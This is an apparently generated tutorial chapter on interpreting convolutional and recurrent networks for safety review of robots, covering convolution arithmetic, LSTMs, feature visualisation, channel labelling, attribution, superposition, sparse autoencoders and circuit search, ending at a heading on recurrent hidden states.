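# Interpreting convolutional and recurrent networks for safety review

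## How convolutional and recurrent networks compute, and what a safety review asks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score in a simulator. The network applies its weights in stages called layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Convolutional networks are designed for data on a grid, especially images. Recurrent networks process data that arrive over time, carrying some numbers forward from each moment to the next. Many robots that steer by camera combine the two.

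Engineers choose a network's layers and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so no design document records what a given layer is for. Interpretability research tries to find this out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations, with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can follow. For a safety reviewer, this work produces an internal account, which is a description of what the components compute and how they produce the output. Writing or judging such an account first requires some arithmetic.

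### Convolution

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, the kernel, across it. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one number of the output. Here is a 3×3 kernel with columns −1, 0 and 1, next to a patch of image that is dark (0) in two columns and bright (1) in the third:

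$$K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows sum to 3. On a uniform patch, the left column cancels the right and the result is 0. So the kernel responds to a vertical edge where brightness rises from left to right; the mirror-image patch gives −3. Across an image whose six columns are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the outputs are 0, 3, 3, 0. The edge shows up twice because the kernel straddles it in two positions.

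(Signal-processing software flips the kernel before sliding it and neural-network software does not, though people call both operations convolution. Since training sets the weights anyway, the network loses nothing by this, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out. A reviewer who checks the example above in a signal-processing library will get −3, however, and should not be alarmed.)

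Each kernel produces an output grid called a channel, and a layer usually applies many kernels in parallel. If the input also has several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a colour image, each kernel has a separate slice of weights for every input channel, and the layer sums the results across those channels. A layer that turns two channels into three with 3×3 slices therefore has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights, however large the image. The layer reuses those weights at every position, so a reviewer who can explain a kernel in one corner of the image can apply the same explanation elsewhere, except near the borders.

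The layer usually adds a constant to the sum, then applies an activation function, a simple non-linear rule, to each number separately. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the example, the 3 stays and the −3 becomes 0, so this channel marks only dark-to-bright edges, and the network needs another kernel for bright-to-dark edges. Without a non-linear step, any number of stacked convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

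A 3×3 kernel fits into a row of six pixels in only four positions, so the output is smaller than the input. Over many layers the loss adds up. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 kernels cut a 240×240 image down to 200×200, and about 30% of the picture goes with the trimmings. Padding prevents this by adding a border, normally of zeros, before the kernel slides (at the left side of a bright image that border produces the same 3 as a real edge, one of the ways padding can affect detection near the frame). Stride is the step by which the kernel moves. A stride of 2 computes every second position and roughly halves the width and height. For input width $i$, kernel width $k$, padding $p$ on each side and stride $s$, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

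$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. An input five pixels wide, with a 3-wide kernel, padding of 1 and stride 2, gives an output three wide. The rounding can hide something. With no padding and stride 2, an input six pixels wide gives two outputs, exactly as an input of five would: the kernel covers columns 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, and never touches the sixth. If that happens in the first layer, the network cannot respond to that strip of the image at all, and a reviewer can discover this with a pencil.

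The receptive field of an activation is the region of the original image that can influence it. In a first layer of 3×3 kernels, it is 3×3 pixels. A second such layer combines 3×3 neighbouring results, whose patches overlap, so its field is 5×5, and a third layer's is 7×7. A larger stride makes the field grow faster. If the first layer has stride 2, the second layer's field is already 7×7. Pooling, which replaces each small window with its average or maximum, also makes the field grow faster. Early layers can therefore respond only to small local patterns such as edges, while later layers can respond to arrangements of them, such as a wheel or a doorway. Nothing outside the receptive field can change the activation, whatever the weights are.

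### Recurrence

A recurrent layer computes

$$h(t+1)=F\big(h(t),\,x(t)\big)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the input at time step $t$, often the activations of convolutional layers, and $h(t)$ is the hidden state, the numbers that the layer carries from one time step to the next. $F$ uses the same weights at every step. In the smallest case, the hidden state is a single number and the rule is $h(t+1)=0.5\,h(t)+x(t)$. If the hidden state starts at zero, an input of 1 followed by zeros produces hidden states of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, approaching zero. If the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.5, the hidden state stays at 1, and if it is 1.1, the hidden state grows without limit.

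Fixed rules of this kind make poor memories, and plain recurrent layers are also hard to train over long sequences. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, replaces the fixed 0.5 with gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the layer computes afresh at every step from the input and the previous hidden state, and then uses as multipliers:

$$c(t+1)=f\odot c(t)+i\odot g,\qquad h(t+1)=o\odot\tanh\big(c(t+1)\big)$$

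The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory $c(t)$ stays, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate $g$ enters, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. An entry stays the same when $f=1$ and $i=0$, and the layer overwrites it when $f=0$ and $i=1$. Between these extremes, small differences compound over time, so a forget gate at 0.9 for twenty steps leaves 12% of the original value, while one at 0.99 leaves 82%. Both $c$ and $h$ pass to the next step, so both belong to the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar but simpler, with two gates and no separate $c$.

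A machine with a narrow view needs such a memory because obstacles are still there after they leave its view. In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) worked with a robot on wheeled legs that had one forward-facing stereo camera. They found that LSTMs and GRUs retained the order of events well but had trouble lining up observations from different viewpoints. A modified unit improved long-range navigation by 23.5% overall. This weakness may depend on the sensors. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) compared the modified unit with an ordinary GRU in preliminary experiments and found no practical difference. They suggest this is probably because their laser scanner covers a wider field. Either way, having a recurrent layer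 is not evidence that a network's hidden state holds a usable map.

An ordinary LSTM also takes its input as a flat list, with no built-in record of which activations were neighbours in the image. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, wanted to forecast rain over Hong Kong from radar maps, where neighbouring locations matter a great deal, so they built the ConvLSTM by replacing the matrix multiplications inside the LSTM with convolutions. Its hidden state is a stack of image-shaped maps, and the next value at each location depends on the nearby input and previous state. A 5×5 kernel between successive states lets information travel two cells per time step, while a 1×1 kernel keeps it in the same cell.

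That difference substantially affects prediction accuracy. On videos of two handwritten digits bouncing around a frame, a two-layer ConvLSTM with 5×5 state kernels reached a prediction error of 3,734 (lower is better). A version with 1×1 state kernels scored 4,783, even though it had more weights and larger input kernels. That was barely better than the 4,832 scored by a conventional LSTM with 143 million weights. ConvLSTM was originally developed for short-term rainfall forecasting, and *Axial-UNet* (2025) still uses one as the baseline for that task.

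### The usual division of labour

In a controller that acts on images, the convolutional layers normally turn each image into a compact set of features, and the recurrent layers combine those features with the hidden state to compute the action. The walking robot of Compton and colleagues, a Unitree G1 humanoid, works this way. Five times a second, one convolutional encoder processes a depth image and another processes a laser scan. A two-layer GRU takes their outputs, along with the goal position and the robot's own motion readings, and a final layer produces a velocity command, which a separate network turns into steps.

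The design is less tidy in detail. Attention layers, which weigh parts of the scan against one another, sit between the laser encoder and the GRU. The visual features also reach the final layer by a second route that bypasses the GRU, so a reviewer who traced only the recurrent part would miss a direct path from picture to action. The image-processing part of a network can also hold memory. The drone controller in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) also ends in a GRU, but one of its encoders takes in a local map that retains objects after they leave the camera's view. In a ConvLSTM, the recurrent layer itself does spatial processing. Dividing a network into image processing and memory is a reasonable first guess when it is unfamiliar, and the wiring diagram will show which paths exist, but not what information they carry.

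### Where these networks still run

Convolutional and recurrent layers no longer dominate machine learning. Transformers, which use attention to compare the items in a window of data with one another, have replaced them in many systems, including some that a reader might expect to find here, such as openpilot, a driver-assistance system used on public roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), by openpilot's developers at comma.ai, describes an image network that is part convolutional and part transformer, followed by a small transformer that takes in the features of the last two seconds. The production model that *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted for a driving competition also has a temporal transformer after its vision encoder. This changes the reviewer's problem because an image older than the window cannot influence a transformer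 of this kind, whereas a recurrent layer has no such cut-off.

Medical imaging has moved in the same direction, at least for large models. Among the studies of general-purpose radiology models in *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), 79.1% used transformers and 11.9% used purely convolutional designs. In *OpenRad* (2026), a repository of open-access radiology models of all sizes, the most common models are convolutional and transformer variants.

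The older designs have lasted best in robots. One example from 2026 is the G1 humanoid, which ran both kinds of layer on board in trials of more than 100 metres, some over several floors. Another is the racing drone that a team from Delft University of Technology used to beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a convolutional network with 3×3 kernels marks the racing gates in each image, and a second network, with only three layers of 64 units, sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. The drone has no recurrent layer. Instead, a Kalman filter, a conventional estimator that combines measurements with a model of the drone's motion, carries information from one moment to the next.

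The third example is a recurrent network that doesn't use vision. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (August 2025) presents an LSTM with fewer than one million weights that keeps the company's humanoid robot Digit balanced while its arms follow motion targets. The company calls the LSTM an "always on" safety layer, but this is the manufacturer's own description, and the LSTM may not control Digit's movement at customers' sites. *Digit's Next Steps*, which covers warehouse work, describes a model-predictive controller that tracks the footsteps, planning ahead with a model of the robot's physics.

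All three machines have to react quickly using the hardware they carry, and a small network helps with that, though three examples are weak evidence of a trend. The vision encoder in the openpilot model has 353 million weights, and the drone's motor network runs on the flight controller's own microprocessor. A reviewer also has a better chance of working out how a small network computes its outputs.

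### What a review has to decide

In a safety review, reviewers decide whether a particular system may be used for a stated purpose under stated conditions, and with what protections. Trials supply much of the evidence. For example, the humanoid policy of Compton and colleagues reached its goal within two minutes in 92.8% of test episodes. A reviewer learns from this how often the policy failed on those courses, but little about why it failed or how it would perform on a staircase unlike any in the test. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that learned navigation policies do not guarantee collision avoidance. Between the navigation network and the legs, they place a separate safety filter that alters velocity commands to avoid collisions, so a reviewer of that robot has to judge the filter too.

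An internal account of a network is supposed to explain why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what networks do and what people understand of how they do it, and warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. It also lists transferring methods beyond transformers as an open problem, so someone reviewing a ConvLSTM cannot assume that the newest tools will work on it.

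How useful an account of a network is to the safety decision depends on the kind of claim it supports. An existence claim says that the network contains a particular mechanism or fault. For a warehouse robot that should stop for people, one such claim is "The network contains a channel that responds to high-visibility vests, and the stop command depends on it." A reviewer can establish this with a modest number of images by changing the channel's activations and recording what happens to the command. The finding holds for those images regardless of what else the network contains. It would be worrying here, because the channel may not respond to a visitor in a grey coat.

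A coverage claim concerns every component, including those that nobody has examined, and every input in a stated set. An example is "Over every image sequence that the camera can record in this warehouse by daylight, nothing except a person in the path changes the stop command." One counterexample would refute this claim, but it would remain unproven even if the network behaved as claimed on a thousand images. Approval usually depends on something like a coverage claim, while interpretability mostly provides evidence for existence claims.

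The racing drone shows the same asymmetry at the level of a whole system. The controller that won the time trial crashed in two of its seven flights. Bahnam and colleagues traced both crashes to an accelerometer that had hit its limit and fed false readings to the Kalman filter. When they replayed one of the crashes with a corrected filter, the estimated path ran straight into the gate, as the drone had. That is good evidence that there was a fault, in the sensing rather than in either network. After the correction the drone completed three flights out of three, which is weak evidence that this fault was gone and no evidence about any other. In a separate race with four drones on the track, the team's drone flew into a competitor because nothing on board could detect other drones. The team had designed it for time trials and for the heats against human pilots. A coverage claim for an otherwise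 empty track could have been true that day and still not have applied to the four-drone race.

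## Tracing how convolutional layers process an image

To check whether the warehouse robot's stop command depends on a channel for high-visibility vests, a reviewer first has to find such a channel and show what it responds to. The usual procedure is to collect the images that most excite a channel, synthesise an input that excites it, label the channel, read the weights that feed it, and trace its effect on the output. Reviewers move back and forth between these steps because later ones often show that the label was wrong.

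Much of the procedure comes from work on InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) argued that people could understand such a network by studying single channels and the weights between them. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) then reported months of work on ten channels in an early layer called mixed3b, each of which responds to curved edges at a particular orientation. (Both papers call a channel a neuron.) InceptionV1 is old now, but these channels are still a good place to learn the method because curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate the channels from the pixels.

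### Collecting the images that excite a channel

The reviewer runs the network over a large set of images and records one channel's activation at every position. Each activation depends only on the patch of the image in its receptive field, so the reviewer crops the image to that patch and sorts the crops by activation.

Judging a channel only by the images that activate it most strongly is a mistake. Curve channel 3b:379 has many clocks among those images, and a hurried reviewer would label it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled crops at every level of activation, including the negative values that the ReLU later turns into zeros. The strongest crops contained clean curves in one orientation, and the weaker ones contained curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Crops with activations near zero contained mostly straight lines. The most negative values came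 from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the channel's preferred orientation, so keeping the values from before the ReLU also shows what suppresses the channel.

Cammarata then sorted over 800 crops by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and crops with no curve. The groups matched the activation levels well. But strong activations are very rare. The channel is active on only 11% of crops, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases were crops he had labelled as having no curve. This left it unclear whether the channel should count as a curve detector. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, which roughly approximates how much it contributes to later layers. A hundred crops with an activation of 1 then count as much as two crops with an activation of 50. By that measure, curves and imperfect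 curves account for 55% of the total.

The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noise, partly because an analysis of the network's computation found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's own computation as evidence against the human label. If a stop command depended on the label "vest", a second person should check the crops.

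The choice of images matters even more. If no photograph in the set shows a visitor in an orange coat, sorting the photographs will not show how the channel responds to such a visitor.

### Synthesising an input

Feature visualisation reduces this dependence on a photograph collection. The reviewer keeps the weights fixed and treats the pixels as the unknowns:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\big[a_c(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

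Here $a_c(x)$ is the activation of channel $c$ for the image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The software starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the quantity in brackets. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this quantity, and repeats both steps, typically hundreds of times.

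For example, the vertical-edge kernel from the previous section outputs the sum of the right column of pixels minus the sum of the left, so the procedure brightens the right column and darkens the left until the pixels reach their limits. The result is a dark-to-bright edge with an activation of 3. The middle column has weights of zero, so its pixels keep their initial noise unless the penalty smooths them. Some of what appears in a synthesised image therefore comes from the penalty rather than the channel.

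Maximising the activation across the whole channel, rather than at one position, tends to fill the image with repeats of a pattern. It is usually better to maximise the value before the ReLU, because a channel that starts at zero after the ReLU gives no gradient to follow. Too small a penalty often produces a fine speckle that activates the channel strongly but means nothing to a person. If the penalty is very large, the image looks natural mainly because of the penalty.

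For the curve channels, the procedure produced curves every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety. Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, since everything in the synthesised image is there because it raised the activation. This evidence counts against the clock theory of 3b:379. But the method only finds what activates a channel most strongly. It could miss that a channel also responds to something unrelated at, say, a third of the strength of its response to curves. The sorted crops are a better guide to these weaker responses.

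A reviewer can also draw test images, which gives exact control over one property at a time. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of varying radius and orientation, and some simple drawings raised a channel's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Each channel responded most strongly at its own orientation, and its activation fell as the next channel's rose, while colour and brightness made little difference. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations. The equivalent test for the robot would use rendered vests at different distances and in different light, and the reviewer would look for similar sudden drops.

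All of this assumes that the reviewer is studying the right network. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a popular visualisation library that included a converted copy of InceptionV1, and found that the conversion had slightly altered one normalisation step. This significantly changed the network's behaviour. Comparing activations between the copy and the original on a few images takes minutes and should come before any of the five steps.

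### Giving the channel a label

People can label channels by looking at the crops and synthesised images, but this is slow and two people may disagree. Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues at MIT published in 2017, replaces this judgement with a score. It needs a collection of images in which people have outlined every instance of many concepts, such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped".

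For each channel, the method finds the threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. Then it compares the marked region $M_c(x)$ with the region $L_k(x)$ that people outlined for concept $k$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{c,k}=\frac{\sum_x |M_c(x)\cap L_k(x)|}{\sum_x |M_c(x)\cup L_k(x)|}$$

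The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with each count totaled over all images before dividing. Suppose that a channel marks 1,000 pixels, people have outlined 3,000 pixels of vest, and 400 pixels are in both. The score is 400 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 400), or 0.11. The original work counted any channel scoring above 0.04 as a detector, so this one would count as a vest detector even though 60% of the pixels it marks are not vest and it misses 87% of the vest pixels. A reviewer who sees "vest detector" in a table of results should ask for the score and these two percentages.

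The reviewer also chooses the list of concepts, and the method can only assign labels from that list. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another study of InceptionV1, describes fifteen channels, in the layer before the curve channels, that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Olah and colleagues think these channels help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Nobody had predicted them, and a list of everyday objects and textures would not have included them.

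The label for a channel is sometimes a matter of taste. One channel in the layer after mixed3b looked like an upward-facing curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles. For a safety review, the choice of name matters little, provided that the reviewer records the images it is based on.

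### Reading the weights

Images and labels describe what a channel responds to, but the weights show how the network computes that response. A channel's kernel has one slice of weights for each channel in the previous layer. Once those earlier channels have labels, each slice shows where in the receptive field an earlier feature excites or suppresses the new channel.

Here is a toy version of a curve detector. The previous layer has three channels, which respond to lines that rise, stay flat or fall from left to right. The new kernel has these three slices:

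$$K_{\text{rising}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&-1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_{\text{flat}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_{\text{falling}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An arch has a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right. Each line matches a weight of 1, so the sum is 3. An upside-down arch matches three weights of −1, so its sum is −3. A flat line across the top row matches a single weight of 1, so its sum is 1. If the layer adds a constant of −1.5 and applies the ReLU, the arch gives 1.5 and the other two give 0. Someone could work out from the slices that this channel detects arches without ever having seen an image that excites it.

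The real weights in InceptionV1 have the same pattern on a larger scale. The curve channels in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and from smaller, cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues show the 5×5 slice that connects an early curve detector to a full one of the same orientation. Its positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around them, so the full detector responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve channel, so one explanation covers most of the family.

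(These slices are slightly idealised. InceptionV1 first applies a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a ReLU, then the 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU.)

Reading weights can reveal structure that images would not. InceptionV1 has a channel that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. The weights show two mirrored sets of channels, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which suppress each other over several layers before a later channel combines them. From the images alone, one might have guessed that the channel responds to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. If a vest detector had the same design, with separate paths for a person's front and back, a fault could affect only one path.

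To test their understanding of the curve channels, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a short program to set the weights of several layers. It followed the algorithm they had inferred from the network but copied none of the network's weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that, on drawn curves, the artificial channels approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. They handled changes in colour and texture less well.

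This is strong evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else. The natural channels also have many smaller weights, which matter to a reviewer worried about rare failures. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand what these weights do, and that they cannot fully rule out that some rare image of another kind also excites the channels.

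The hand-written circuit has around 50,000 weights and InceptionV1 has more than five million, so this work explained at most 1% of the network. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. They also say that they understood the basics at first glance, and that the photographs and synthesised images for most channels give a fair idea of their function within seconds. A sensible review would therefore look briefly at every channel, then read weights only for the few that strongly affect a safety-critical output.

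### Following the effect on the output

Finding those few channels requires attribution, which divides an output into contributions from channels or pixels. This is simple across a single layer because the value before the ReLU is a sum, and each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight. In the toy example, the arch's score of 1.5 consists of 1 from each line channel and −1.5 from the constant. Cammarata and colleagues used this kind of attribution to investigate why clocks excited 3b:379 and found that the contributions came from the curves.

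Over several layers, the non-linear steps make the division ambiguous, and the reviewer has to choose a method. A common one multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This can go badly wrong when the output has levelled off. Suppose that a vest channel's activation $v$ affects a stop score as

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-v)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 as $v$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $v=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives the vest channel no credit, although removing it would reduce the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a widely used alternative, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. From a baseline of 0, the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. But from a baseline of 1, the contribution is 0 again, so the choice of baseline needs a justification.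 For a robot, an empty aisle is probably a more sensible baseline than a black image.

Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a heat map over the image. For each channel $c$ in a late convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the output $y$ over all $N$ positions, and uses the averages to weight the channels' maps:

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_c(p)},\qquad M(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c A_c(p)\Big)$$

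The map is coarse. In many classifiers the last convolutional layer has a 7×7 grid for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell represents 32×32 pixels. The final ReLU also removes evidence against the output. That may be fine for explaining why a classifier chose "dog", but a safety reviewer wants to see what suppresses a stop command, so it is better to leave that ReLU out.

Newer methods search for a small part of the image that is enough for the classifier to reach the same decision. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a separate small network for each image to hide as many pixels as possible while keeping the classifier's decision and internal activations about the same. During training, they also fill the hidden area with random noise and require the decision to stay the same. For one photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough. The method is also useful for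 finding shortcuts. In another photograph, the mask kept the leash as well as the dog, which suggests that the classifier was using leashes to identify dogs.

The classifier's confidence in the first dog rose from 0.26 for the full photograph to 0.53 for the masked one, so hiding the background had changed the computation that the mask was supposed to explain. The mask also covers either one distinctive patch of the dog or the whole animal, depending on the settings. Suhail and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage over Grad-CAM, and their masks look tidier in the examples they show. But a tidier mask is not necessarily more accurate, and some older attribution methods produce convincing pictures even after researchers have scrambled the network's weights.

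The remaining option is to interfere with the channel directly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it to study cause and effect. Ablation, which replaces a channel's activations with zeros or with their average, is an intervention. When the InceptionV1 team removed a channel for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The reviewer would test the robot's supposed vest channel in the same way, and could use attribution to choose which of several hundred channels to try first.

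### When one channel responds to several things

Many channels have more than one meaning, although the procedure so far assumes that each has only one. One channel in a later layer of InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle feature common to all three and found none. The synthesised images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Such channels, called polysemantic, make weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two channels with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships.

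A layer can represent more features than it has channels. InceptionV1 has a channel that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves channels for other uses. Later layers can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

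A small example shows how this works. Take a layer with two channels, ignore the ReLU for now, and give three features these directions:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding the products, which gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct reading for all three features. But if the first two features occur together, both of their readings drop to ½. Two channels allow only two directions at right angles, but a layer with hundreds of channels allows an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the interference can be much smaller.

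Features that share channels tend to do so because they seldom appeared together in training, and they interfere with each other when they do. An object that rarely appeared beside a vest in training could therefore weaken the vest signal when the two are shown together, and safety tests that show each object separately would miss this.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a channel can also be polysemantic without such crowding. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two channels, each channel responds to both features, yet a change of axes separates them perfectly. The features do not interfere with each other, but they look mixed to someone reading one channel at a time.

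In both cases, the remedy is to look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of channels. A sparse autoencoder does this automatically. It is a small separate network that takes the activations $x$ of all channels at one position and reconstructs them from a long list of directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The numbers $f_i(x)$ are never negative and measure how strongly each feature is present. Training minimises

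$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second rewards using few features at a time, and it includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise satisfy the term by making $f_i$ tiny and $d_i$ very long. In the example with two channels, an autoencoder with three directions could describe the activations (−½, √3/2) with the second feature alone, whereas reading the channels separately would show activity in both.

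Gorton applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1 in 2024, with between two and eight times as many features as channels. Each autoencoder processed five billion activation samples. Most positions in an image, such as plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often to save computing time. In the last two of the five layers, each autoencoder covered only one branch, because Gorton assumed that a feature probably stays within the branch whose kernel size suits it. Both choices are reasonable, but as a result the features describe weak activations less fully and do not capture combinations across branches in those two layers.

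The most interesting result was in the curve family. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed that none of its ten channels responded strongly to certain orientations, and had suggested that some "double curve" channels, which respond to two different orientations, helped fill these gaps. The autoencoder found separate curve features for several of the missing orientations. These features were spread over multiple channels, so a careful inventory of channels had missed them, even though the people who made it knew the layer well and the curve family was the best understood in the network.

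Gorton also examined one of the double curve channels. It split mainly into three features: two ordinary curve detectors, and a third that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger $\lambda$. In these, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew. This supports the suspicion, but also shows that the list of features depends partly on the reviewer's choice of $\lambda$. It would be prudent to train several autoencoders with different settings and rely only on the features that recur.

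Gorton calls the paper a "very early report". It presents selected examples, which Gorton believes reflect a more general trend, but it does not test this systematically. Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard tool for language models, and researchers have learned more about how they fail. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists features that never activate, duplicate features, features that absorb or split one another, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. There is no obvious reason why sparse autoencoders trained on image networks would avoid these problems.

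### Finding circuits automatically

Since reading 50,000 weights took months, researchers have tried to automate the search for circuits. The user chooses a set of images that represent a behaviour, such as photographs of crocodiles. An algorithm scores every channel or connection by its importance to those images and removes those with low scores. A typical score for a weight $w$ is $|w\cdot\partial y/\partial w|$, which estimates how much the output $y$ would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 1. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the weight, so it can fail in the same way as the stop score above.

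Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used scores like these to break convolutional networks into small subnetworks. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a similar search in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with one circuit for each of its thousand categories. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure the researchers devised for the purpose.

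That is a large reduction, but AlexNet's convolutional layers have more than two million weights, and 5% of those would still be over 100,000, about twice as many as in the hand-written curve circuit. Isolating a circuit also does not explain how it works. If a circuit for "stop for a person" reproduced 85% of the network's performance, the case of the visitor in the grey coat might fall in the other 15%, and in that case the discarded connections would be the ones to study.

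EXP-CAM takes a different route and finds a circuit for a single image. After masking the image, Suhail and colleagues rank the channels in each layer by their energy, the square root of the sum of their squared activations, and keep a fixed number. They score the connection from channel $s$ to channel $d$ as

$$w_{s\to d}=\lVert W_{d,s}\rVert_1\cdot E_s$$

where $E_s$ is the energy of the source channel and $\lVert W_{d,s}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights between them. They also compute versions that use gradients. The calculation is quick and gives a readable diagram of which channels were busy. But the user decides how many channels to keep, so a small circuit is not in itself a discovery. And the absolute values hide the difference between excitation and suppression. In the toy arch detector, all three slices would get the same weight total of 2, with no sign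 that each contains a −1 as well as a 1. Anyone using such a diagram should go back to the signed weights before describing what the circuit computes.

The choice of images affects these methods even more than it affects the labelling of single channels. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping a few photographs for equivalent ones can change the resulting circuit unpredictably, and proposes keeping only the components that remain stable when the set changes. A simple precaution for the robot would be to divide the vest photographs into several groups, taken on different days and in different aisles, and run the search on each. A channel that appears in only one group may respond more to the aisle than to the vest.

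## Tracing how recurrent layers reach a decision

When a worker in a high-visibility vest steps in front of the warehouse robot and then passes behind a shelf, the vest channel stops responding, but the robot should keep waiting. Whether it does depends on its hidden state, which the methods for convolutional layers do little to explain. A hidden state may contain hundreds of numbers that all change at every time step, and few of them mean much alone. Researchers usually treat the whole hidden state as one point moving through a space with an axis for each number, and look for where the point comes to rest.

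### Finding where the hidden state rests

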